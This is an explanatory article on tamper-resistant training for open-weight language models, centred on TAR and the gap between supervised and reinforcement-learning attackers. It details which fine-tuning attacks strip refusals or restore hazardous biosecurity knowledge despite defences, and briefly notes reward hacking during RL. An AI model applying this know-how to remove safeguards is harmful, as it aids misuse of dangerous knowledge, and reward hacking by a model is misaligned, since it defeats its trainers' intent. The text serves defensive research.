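# Tamper-Resistant Training Against Reinforcement-Learning Attackers

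## How supervised and reinforcement-learning attackers change a model

An AI model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, run it and train it further. Before releasing such a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge. These safeguards are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards with more training. A tampering attack changes a released model's weights to remove a safeguard or add a restricted ability. Tamper-resistant training is meant to build safeguards that survive such attacks.

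Most defences of this kind are designed to resist supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the attacker supplies example answers and trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A defence that blocks SFT may not block RL, because the two methods change the weights differently and require different things from the attacker.

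### Why the defender moves only once

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a bad version. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Filters shipped with an open model help little, since anyone who runs the model can switch them off. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that developers cannot roll back all copies of a model once its weights are public.

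The defender therefore does all of their work before release. The attacker can then study the finished safeguard and restart from the original download whenever an attempt fails.

Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists steering (adding signals to the model's internal activations), pruning (deleting parts of the network) and merging with other models, among others, and reports that current safeguards typically fail against the whole range of methods. Researchers have measured fine-tuning best. According to Casper and colleagues, ordinary safety training and "unlearning" fail within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Papers that propose stronger defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams attack the same defences, the best of them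 last several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough data and training, and that the realistic goal is to make the job "sufficiently onerous". They also point out that each defence that trains against simulated tampering uses a narrow class of attacks.

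### Two aims: removing refusals and building an ability

An attacker may want the model to stop refusing. In this case, the knowledge is already in the weights, and safety training has only made the model unlikely to use it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, model such an attacker, who wants to get answers cheaply to requests that the model should refuse. Their attacker also needs the model to stay competent, a requirement that earlier work tended to neglect. A model that answers everything but can no longer reason or write code is of little use for a complicated task.

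Other attackers may want the model to do something it could not do before, such as complete a long task on its own. Benign research shows that reinforcement learning can help with this. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model that solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at a separate set of tasks raised this to about 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. The reward was 1 if the model's final patch passed the project's tests and 0 if not, less a penalty for taking too many steps. Part of the early gain came from better command formatting, since bad formatting had caused most of the original model's failures, but the later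 gain is harder to explain that way.

Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm most of this field now uses, found that RL improved a 7-billion-parameter model's majority vote over many attempts, but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. The paper attributed the gain to RL bringing forward correct answers the model could already produce. Golubev and colleagues, however, found that the share of problems their model solved at least once in ten tries rose from 43% to 58% during the RL stage. The two studies differ in task, model size and method, so they don't settle the question. Together they suggest that unlocking an ability is hard to distinguish from building one, and that a large gain in reliability may be as useful to an attacker as a new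 skill.

The two aims still call for different safeguards. Refusal training matters for the second aim only when the training tasks resemble requests that the model refuses. A person who trains an agent on ordinary programming problems may never encounter a refusal.

### Training by imitation

The SFT attacker needs a dataset of prompts x and target answers y, and lowers this loss:

L_SFT(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(y | x) ], with x and y drawn from the dataset

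Here θ is the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The loss falls as the supplied answers become more probable. Every answer counts equally, regardless of its quality or how likely the model was to produce it. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so in practice the attacker sums or averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. The choice of dataset fixes the direction of training before training begins.

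### One step of reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues divide an RL step into four stages. The attacker samples several rollouts from the current model for a prompt, where a rollout is one complete answer or, for an agent, one sequence of actions. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward. From the rewards the attacker computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better or worse it did than expected. The update then raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side, and the RL one is:

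L_RL(θ) = −E[ A(x, y) · log π_θ(y | x) ], with y sampled from the model itself

So the formula changes in two places. The answers come from the model, and each carries a weight A, which may be negative.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate A. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network of about the same size to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath*, drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

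A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage.

If a model makes four attempts at a programming problem and only the third passes the test, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is about 0.43, dividing by the number of rollouts as Feng and colleagues do. Each failure gets an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58, and the success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73. The advantages sum to zero, and the update shifts probability from the three failed attempts towards the one that worked.

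If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. The formula would then give 0/0, so implementations such as that of Golubev and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages exactly zero. The same happens if all four succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these cases "silent groups". The prompt contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, except in the many versions of GRPO that include a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. That penalty still applies in a silent group, but it only pulls the weights back towards the reference.

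A group of rollouts gives no training signal if all of them succeed or all fail, which is common when success is rare. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, this happens in a group of G rollouts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With G = 4, that is about 32% at p = 0.25 and 96% at p = 0.01. Sixteen rollouts per prompt would lower the second figure to 85%, so an attacker can get some signal by using more compute. Each informative group also raises p, which makes the next one more likely. But if p is zero on every prompt, no number of rollouts will produce a signal.

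Silent groups slow down ordinary training too. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system that discards them and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. Adding this step raised its 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points. Filtering helps only when some groups have mixed results, as they did there.

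### What the RL attacker needs, and what comes out

An RL attacker doesn't have to supply answers, which Feng and colleagues count as a major practical advantage. In their experiments, the RL attacker used the same harmful queries as the SFT attacker but not the accompanying responses. Casper and colleagues had left open whether the difficulty of obtaining training data might hold attackers back. RL reduces that difficulty for an attacker who would otherwise have to find expert answers to dangerous questions, but the work shifts to building tasks that a program can grade. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 programming tasks and kept 7,249 after removing those with faulty tests, unclear descriptions or excessive complexity. Each task also needed a working software environment in which to run the tests.

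Training on the model's own output also affects how much of its other abilities the model keeps. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models had lost much less of their earlier ability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which measures how much their output probabilities differ, predicted the loss. The fit was close in a small image-recognition experiment (R² of 0.96) and looser in the language models (0.71).

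Their explanation is that RL can only reweight answers the model already gives with some probability, so among the many ways to solve a task it settles on one near the starting point. SFT instead trains the model toward the answers in the dataset, however far they are from that starting point. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned a model by SFT on answers from an RL-trained model, and it forgot as little as the RL-trained model had, which shows that the RL algorithm itself is not needed to limit forgetting.

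Shenfeld and colleagues used only harmless tasks. If the pattern carries over to tampering, an RL attacker gets a model that complies and has kept its skills, which is the combination Feng and colleagues warn about. That would also be a problem for defences that rely on a tampered model becoming useless. Feng and colleagues describe some of these defences as planting traps along the path that supervised training takes, so that the model's abilities collapse when an attacker follows it. An RL attacker may follow a different path. However, the evidence that this path is shorter concerns the model's outputs, not its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change did not reliably track forgetting.

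### Exploration and entropy

An SFT attacker gets a training signal from every example. An RL attacker gets one only where rollouts for the same prompt earn different rewards, and so depends on exploration, the sampling of varied rollouts through which reinforcement learning finds behaviour to reward. The usual measure of how much variety a model offers is entropy, which describes how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens:

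H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. Averaging the entropy over the token positions in a rollout gives a single figure for that rollout.

Entropy tends to fall during RL because training concentrates probability on whatever has scored well so far. *DAPO* reports that entropy dropped quickly in its first runs, until the answers in some groups were nearly identical. It attributes part of the problem to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update may move a probability. Under the usual setting, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the rise of a token at 0.9 is effectively unlimited by clipping. Rare behaviour therefore becomes more likely only slowly, even after training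 has found and rewarded it. *RePO* (2025) also lists low diversity, along with tasks that are too easy or too hard, as a cause of equal rewards.

A defender could try to exploit this dependence by making the model's answers to harmful prompts so predictable that exploration finds nothing. Feng and colleagues support this idea with a proof that the gradient shrinks as entropy does. But the attacker needs answers that differ in reward, and high entropy doesn't guarantee this. Four refusals with different wordings all get the same reward under a strict pass-or-fail check. Variety in wording is also hard to eliminate. A model that gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99 at every position will repeat a particular 500-token answer word for word less than 1% of the time.

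### Who grades the rollouts

The source of the reward therefore matters. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check of success, such as a passed test or a matching final answer. Earlier RL on language models used a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its common name and defined it as replacing the reward model with a checking function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games as suitable fields.

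A learned judge can grade things that no simple program can, such as whether a reply to a harmful request actually complies. But RL searches for whatever scores well, including answers that the judge scores highly for the wrong reasons, a failure known as reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its mathematics and coding runs for this reason. Its R1-Zero model was trained using only checks on answers and format, with no human-written reasoning to imitate, and its average AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the company later added preference judges for general helpfulness, it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use had led to reward hacking. Automatic checks avoid the errors of a learned judge, but a program can still pass its tests without being correct.

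The attacker's two aims roughly correspond to these two kinds of reward. Removing refusals usually takes a learned judge, and Feng and colleagues used one trained on a large set of safe and unsafe replies. Verifiable rewards are suited to teaching a model to complete tasks, and developers of open models already use them at scale. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the training of Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight programming model, across 20,000 parallel environments.

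The kind of reward also affects how easily a group of responses ends up giving no training signal. A pass-or-fail check gives four failures the same reward of zero. A learned judge like the one Feng and colleagues used returns a continuous number, and four refusals will seldom get exactly the same one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small gaps, so rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 produce practically the same advantages as 0, 0, 1, 0. Much of that signal may be noise in the judge. Still, a defence that relies on equal rewards is harder to achieve against a learned judge than against a pass-or-fail check.

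### How defenders rehearse an attack

Many defences against supervised fine-tuning (SFT) attackers, including TAR, simulate the attack in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful examples for a number of steps. In the outer loop, the defender measures how harmful the copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while another part of the loss protects ordinary performance. The cycle then repeats with a new attack. If the simulated attacker used RL instead, every step of the inner loop would first have to generate and grade a batch of rollouts. Feng and colleagues add that RL is harder to anticipate because its course depends on what the model happens to sample, whereas SFT moves steadily towards fixed answers.

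### What would count as a successful defence

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, proposed a standard for judging such defences. They assume the attacker can run a limited number of training steps, too few to train a capable model from scratch. An attacker who could do that would not need the defended model. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and a threshold that the model should not cross. The standard then sets four conditions.

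Resistance is the central one, and it has a strong and a weak form. Under strong resistance, harmfulness stays below the threshold however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, harmfulness eventually crosses the threshold, and the defender tries to make this take more training than the attacker can pay for. Given the record that Casper and colleagues describe, weak resistance is the achievable form, and even that may offer little protection. They note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

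Stability requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original, and Rosati and colleagues add that the model should not become easier to trick with clever prompts. Generalization requires the defence to hold when the attacker uses examples from the same field that the defender has never seen, and ideally when the field itself changes, say from toxic text to harmful question-answering. Trainability means that others can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes at about the usual speed. Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected, but they expect that even well-meaning users would otherwise have a reason to break the defence.

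They wrote these conditions for supervised attacks and said that future defences should also consider reinforcement learning. Most of the framework carries over, but some of the measurements need to change. Total computation would be a fairer measure of the budget than training steps, since an RL step includes generating the rollouts. Generalization has to cover the reward as well as the prompts, because an attacker may grade answers by a rule that the defender never tried. Trainability has to include harmless reinforcement learning, because a defender who suppressed exploration everywhere would stop the attacker but would also prevent a team like Golubev and colleagues from improving the model's programming.

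## TAR: a defence trained against simulated supervised fine-tuning

Researchers simulated fine-tuning attacks during training before TAR existed. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models, which are meant to be hard to fine-tune for a chosen harmful task. Their method, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), runs a simulated attacker in an inner loop, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attacker's loss stays high. They developed it for BERT-style models, an older family of language models, to block a single binary classification task. SOPHON (Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to image classifiers and small image generators. It alternates between updates that suppress the attacker's learning and updates that preserve ordinary performance.

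*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a model that writes text, Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. The paper calls its method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* mainly uses TAR to keep specialist knowledge from attackers. It measures this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, but not the hazardous knowledge itself. Guessing gives 25%, so the defence works if accuracy stays near 25% after an attack. To check how much general knowledge the model loses, the paper uses MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and leaves out the subjects related to the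 safeguard.

TAR is designed for an attacker who has full access to the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. Withstanding such an attacker is weak resistance in Rosati and colleagues' terms, because the defence only has to hold until the attacker's computing budget runs out.

### The training loop

TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering by itself. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call Random Mapping. It trains the model on text about the hazardous subject (the forget set) until its internal activations for each token line up with a fixed random vector. An ordinary next-token loss on harmless text (the retain set) preserves the model's other abilities.

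The main phase then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Take the current weights θ and attack them with 64 steps of supervised fine-tuning.
2. Compute a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked weights, using hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack and compute a retain loss on harmless text.
4. Add the gradients of the two losses, each with its own weighting, and use the sum to update θ.

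The defender is therefore trying to minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where the average E runs over the simulated attacks, and the two λ values set the balance between resistance and ordinary performance. For biosecurity, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1. The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the usual next-token loss on harmless text x. The second term penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations h_θ(x) and h_0(x), its activations at the start of this phase.

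For biosecurity, there were six simulated attackers, each combining one of three choices of training text with one of two learning rates. Two of the choices were collections of biology text, and the third started with harmless text and switched to biology partway through. Tamirisa and colleagues set aside a fifth of each forget set for step 2, because earlier work on this type of training had found worse results without separate data.

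### Why entropy worked better than a negated loss

MLAC used the negative of the attacker's loss as its tamper-resistance loss, so the defender tries to raise the cross-entropy that the attacker lowers. For each token, the cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

Maximising the attacker's loss may make training diverge, because −log p has no upper limit. A probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of 6.9, and one in a billion gives 20.7. Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss to prevent divergence, but the model still learned to make the attacker's loss very high in the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

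TAR replaces the negated loss with negative entropy, so the defender maximises the attacked model's entropy. Entropy cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.76 for Llama 3's 128,256 tokens. At that maximum, the model gives every token the same probability, so the attacker's cross-entropy is also about 11.76.

With this loss, entropy eventually reached a high level at every step of the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value, whereas the older objective had only raised its starting point. The plateau also lasted beyond the 64 steps simulated in training. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, and entropy stayed near its maximum for about the first 200 steps. The same attack broke a model protected by LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, in fewer than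 20 steps.

The effect of high entropy on an RL attacker is less clear. Feng and colleagues want entropy on harmful prompts to be low so that exploration has nothing to find, whereas TAR raises it on hazardous text. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over 128,256 tokens writes gibberish, and if every rollout is gibberish, they all fail and the group gives no signal. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guesses are right a quarter of the time, so they could still provide a signal. Tamirisa and colleagues ran no RL attack, so their results can't show which effect would dominate.

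### Getting a gradient through the attack

In step 2, the loss depends on the attacked weights, but the defender can only change the weights from before the attack. Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how each of the 64 fine-tuning steps depends on the starting weights, which takes a great deal of computation for a model with billions of parameters.

Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this with a straight-through estimator. They write the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + a, where a is the total change the attack made, and treat a as a constant. Moving θ by a small amount then moves θ′ by exactly the same amount, so

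∇_θ L_TR(θ′) ≈ ∇_θ′ L_TR(θ′)

The defender computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. Suppose a model had a single weight of 1.0 and the attack moved it to 0.6. The defender would measure the slope of the loss at 0.6 and use it to adjust the original weight of 1.0. This estimate leaves out how a different starting weight would have changed the attack.

The shift a in this formula need not come from supervised fine-tuning. A defender could in principle run an RL attack, record the final weights and apply the same rule. Tamirisa and colleagues did not try this, and they justify the approximation with earlier work on supervised inner loops.

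### Reusing one attack many times

The defence should hold however long the attacker trains, so the defender should simulate attacks of many lengths. Running one attack of each length from 1 to 64 steps would take 2,080 fine-tuning steps for every outer step. But a single 64-step attack includes all the shorter ones, since its weights after 10 steps are the same as those of an attack that stopped there. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore run one attack and compute the tamper-resistance loss at points along its path, for example every fourth step. They use the same batch of hazardous text at each point to reduce noise and keep a running total of the gradients to save memory.

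The points on one path are not independent, so they sample attacks less well than separate runs would. Training also still takes a lot of computation. Over 750 outer steps, the defender performs 48,000 steps of simulated attack, and training a model of only 8 billion parameters needed eight A100 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. PATCHER, a later defence whose developers also retested TAR, saves computation by reusing simulated attacks in a different way.

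Longer simulated attacks gave better protection. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of the model with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. As the inner loop grew, the attacker's loss stayed higher and took longer to drop. They settled on 64 steps to balance protection against compute. A defender who simulated RL would face the same trade-off but need more compute.

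### Results on Llama 3

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model with 26 different fine-tuning set-ups, and the chemical and cybersecurity models with 24 each. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the figures for attacked models are averages over the attacks.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
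|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Biosecurity is the most informative row, because the undefended model scored highest there. The four unlearning methods in the comparison all scored between 61% and 66% after the attacks. One of them, which maximised entropy on the hazardous text directly without simulating an attack, scored 65.8%. So maximising entropy alone doesn't explain TAR's result, which comes mostly from the simulated attacks.

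Adapted versions of two earlier methods, SOPHON and MLAC, also did worse than TAR. The SOPHON version, rebuilt for language models, left general knowledge at 27%, barely above guessing and too low for the model to be usable. The MLAC version kept general knowledge at 49%, but biosecurity accuracy climbed back to 50.6%.

TAR substantially reduced general knowledge, by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects. The defender can choose a milder setting. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, general knowledge was 62.5% and biosecurity accuracy after attack was 39.9%. Raising λ_TR to 4 increased resistance, lowering biosecurity accuracy after attack by 4.7 points, but it also lowered general knowledge by 7.8 points.

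Further tests used each of the two training phases alone. With only Random Mapping, biosecurity accuracy was 27.3% before the attacks and 61.6% after them. With only the simulated attacks, it was 47.3% before and 35.5% after. Random Mapping therefore makes the released model look safe, but the safeguard lasts because of the training against simulated attacks.

It is odd for a model to know less about a subject after being trained on it. Tamirisa and colleagues report a related effect with the full method, where models that resist an attack also end up with low general knowledge. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is up to the attacker. Part of the protection therefore comes from damage to the model during the attack. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on harmless tasks, RL preserves more of a model's abilities than supervised fine-tuning. An RL attacker might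 therefore avoid some of that damage, but tests with supervised attacks can't show whether it would.

An honest user could also run into the problem if their training data happened to include text on the forbidden subject. The model could still learn from unrelated data. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics text raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

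### Much smaller gains on refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3's existing refusals durable. The simulated attacker trained on harmful answers for 64 steps, as before. Entropy was no longer a suitable loss, because the model should write a clear refusal. They instead used direct preference optimization (DPO), which rewards the model for giving a refusal higher probability than a harmful answer to the same prompt. The main phase lasted 100 outer steps.

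They then ran five supervised attacks and measured how often jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, drew a harmful response. In the paper's tables, the average was 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary model, though the TAR figure in the text is 61.7%. Before any tampering, the TAR model was less safe than the ordinary one, with jailbreaks succeeding 31.4% of the time against 14.7%. Its conversation quality score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

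TAR is thus a minor obstacle to an attacker who only wants a model to stop refusing, even when the attacker uses the supervised fine-tuning that TAR simulates in training. The argument for using TAR depends on how well it restricts access to hazardous knowledge.

### What happened when one attack was missing

The attacker who starts on harmless text and then switches to the hazardous subject was a late addition. Earlier versions of TAR had not simulated this attack, and it broke them. Tamirisa and colleagues report what changed when they added it to the training set:

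| Biosecurity accuracy after attack | Two-stage attack not simulated | Two-stage attack simulated |
|---|---|---|
| The two-stage attackers | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| All 26 attackers | 44.9% | 35.2% |

It kept accuracy close to chance under the two-stage attack, which otherwise recovered most of the undefended model's accuracy. The test attackers trained for 500 steps, compared with 64 for the simulated attacker, and divided the two kinds of text differently.

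The average in the lower row of the table includes the two-stage attackers, so it could mislead. Without them, the average for the remaining 24 attackers fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%. Training against the added attack therefore also improved resistance to others, which shows that simulated attacks do give the model some general resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues present the result as evidence that a defender can patch a weakness once someone has found it.

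In the same results, a small change to the attack was enough to beat the earlier version of TAR. Both versions faced supervised attackers that used the same loss and similar text, and the attacker that beat the earlier one differed mainly in the order of its data. RL differs much more, including in where the training answers come from. Resistance might still carry over to RL, as it did to the 24 other attackers, but those were all similar to the attackers used in training.

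TAR's results against other unfamiliar attacks were mixed. It resisted attacks that used text from a collection absent from its training, and attacks that used several different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. It was less reliable against unfamiliar learning rates and against low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. All the test attackers used supervised fine-tuning, which Tamirisa and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the resources needed to apply TAR to larger models.

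### Repeating the same attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the released biosecurity model and the original code. They ran three attacks from the first version of the TAR paper five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. The TAR paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60% accuracy for all three attacks.

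Tamirisa and colleagues found that the cause was a data-loading library that had been overriding their random seeds. As a result, the test attacks used examples in the same orders as the simulated attacks in TAR's training. After correcting this, they still found consistent resistance over 500 steps with different orders, but results varied widely at 1,000 steps. The first version of the paper had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

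The attacks by Qi and colleagues lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't directly contradict the corrected claim. But the difference matters little in practice. Extra steps take little compute, as Casper and colleagues note, so an attacker who fails after 500 steps will continue or start again with a new seed.

Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR works when it does. In the first few steps of an attack, the gradients were extremely large and the loss shot up. They suspect that the resulting oversized updates wreck the model before it can learn anything. When they made the attack start more gently, the spike largely disappeared and the model reliably recovered its biosecurity knowledge, with no noticeable extra overhead. This suggests that TAR works partly by making a particular style of training unstable. If so, its resistance to an RL attacker would depend on the stability of the first RL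 updates, and no supervised test can measure that stability.

In another of their attacks, they fine-tuned the TAR model only on harmless text from the set that the defence was supposed to retain, and much of the biosecurity accuracy came back. The attack supplied no hazardous facts, so the facts must still have been in the weights. This is worrying for defence against RL, because RL is good at eliciting what a model can already produce. However, unlike the harmless fine-tuning, an RL attack needs at least some successful rollouts to begin with.

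A low test score can also result from how the questions are asked. The first released TAR model's accuracy on WMDP rose from about 25% to over 45%, without any tampering, when testers put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the model's full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous material accidentally included in their retain data. They cleaned the data and trained a second version, which did not have this weakness.

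The second version had other problems. It often answered simple biology questions, such as what microbiology is, with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The loss on MMLU, the test used in the TAR paper, had been only about ten points, but each MMLU answer is a single letter, so the score is a poor guide to whether a model can still write a coherent paragraph. The TAR model also complied more often with harmful requests outside biology, with its rate on one benchmark rising from 4.3% to 18.8%.

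Finally, Qi and colleagues object to averaging results across attacks. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the defender should report the worst case. In the corrected list of 26 biosecurity attackers, 20 train on the same biology collection with different settings, and only two use LoRA, the method that both teams found effective. An average over this list reflects how many variants of each attack the testers included more than it reflects the risk.

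### TamperBench: searching for the strongest attack

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, built a common test for open-weight models that addresses several of these complaints. They attacked 21 models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, in nine ways each. For every pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. That result counted only if the attacked model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. Without this rule, some searches produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability.

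The harmful score in this study runs from 0 to 1 and comes from StrongREJECT, a method for grading whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. Under the worst of the nine attacks, all 21 models scored above 0.74.

The TAR model's worst case was 0.12 lower than the 0.88 of undefended Llama 3. This was one of the few improvements among the defended models, but it came with a large loss of ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the original. Some of the loss was due to formatting, since 22% of the model's answers lacked the requested letter, but a more lenient grader only raised the score to 0.24. The search measures lost ability relative to each model's own starting point, so an attack that counts as successful against TAR still leaves the attacker with a weak model.

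TAR's measured protection depends on the grader. Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller model that they could run locally, and the average score over the malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for undefended Llama 3. TAR may therefore offer more protection than the main results suggest. Both graders measure compliance with harmful requests, which was TAR's weaker area from the start.

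They also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered the average harmful score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no effect on the other two models. Four of the other defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both instruction-trained models.

Because several of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, Hossain and colleagues also ran a mild attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful, and searched for better defence settings against it. For a variant of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new settings reduced the harmful score after the mild attack from 0.39 to 0.22. They hardly helped against the full-strength version of the attack, where the scores for both defences in the experiment stayed at 0.82 or higher with or without the new settings.

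None of the nine attacks in the published benchmark uses a reward. Eight are forms of supervised fine-tuning, including two on harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs. The toolkit accepts new attacks, so other researchers could add one that uses RL. It would need its own search, because RL adds choices such as the reward and the number of rollouts per prompt, and running 40 trials would take far more compute. Until someone does this, a good TamperBench score is evidence only about supervised attacks.

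### The attackers that newer defences assume

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls robustness to harmful fine-tuning an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. An attacker who only wants to switch off refusals may therefore not need RL. These methods are less able to replace RL when the attacker wants to teach the model a task it can't yet do.

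New defences still assume a supervised attacker, often one with less freedom than TAR's. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that fine-tunes models for customers, where a customer uploads a dataset with some harmful examples among the ordinary ones. The defence first moves the model to a region where the loss on harmful examples is flat, so that those examples produce only small gradients. It simulates a single gradient step to find out how much an attacker could gain nearby. During the customer's fine-tuning, it then gives less weight to examples that look harmful. This reweighting only works if the defender runs the training, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

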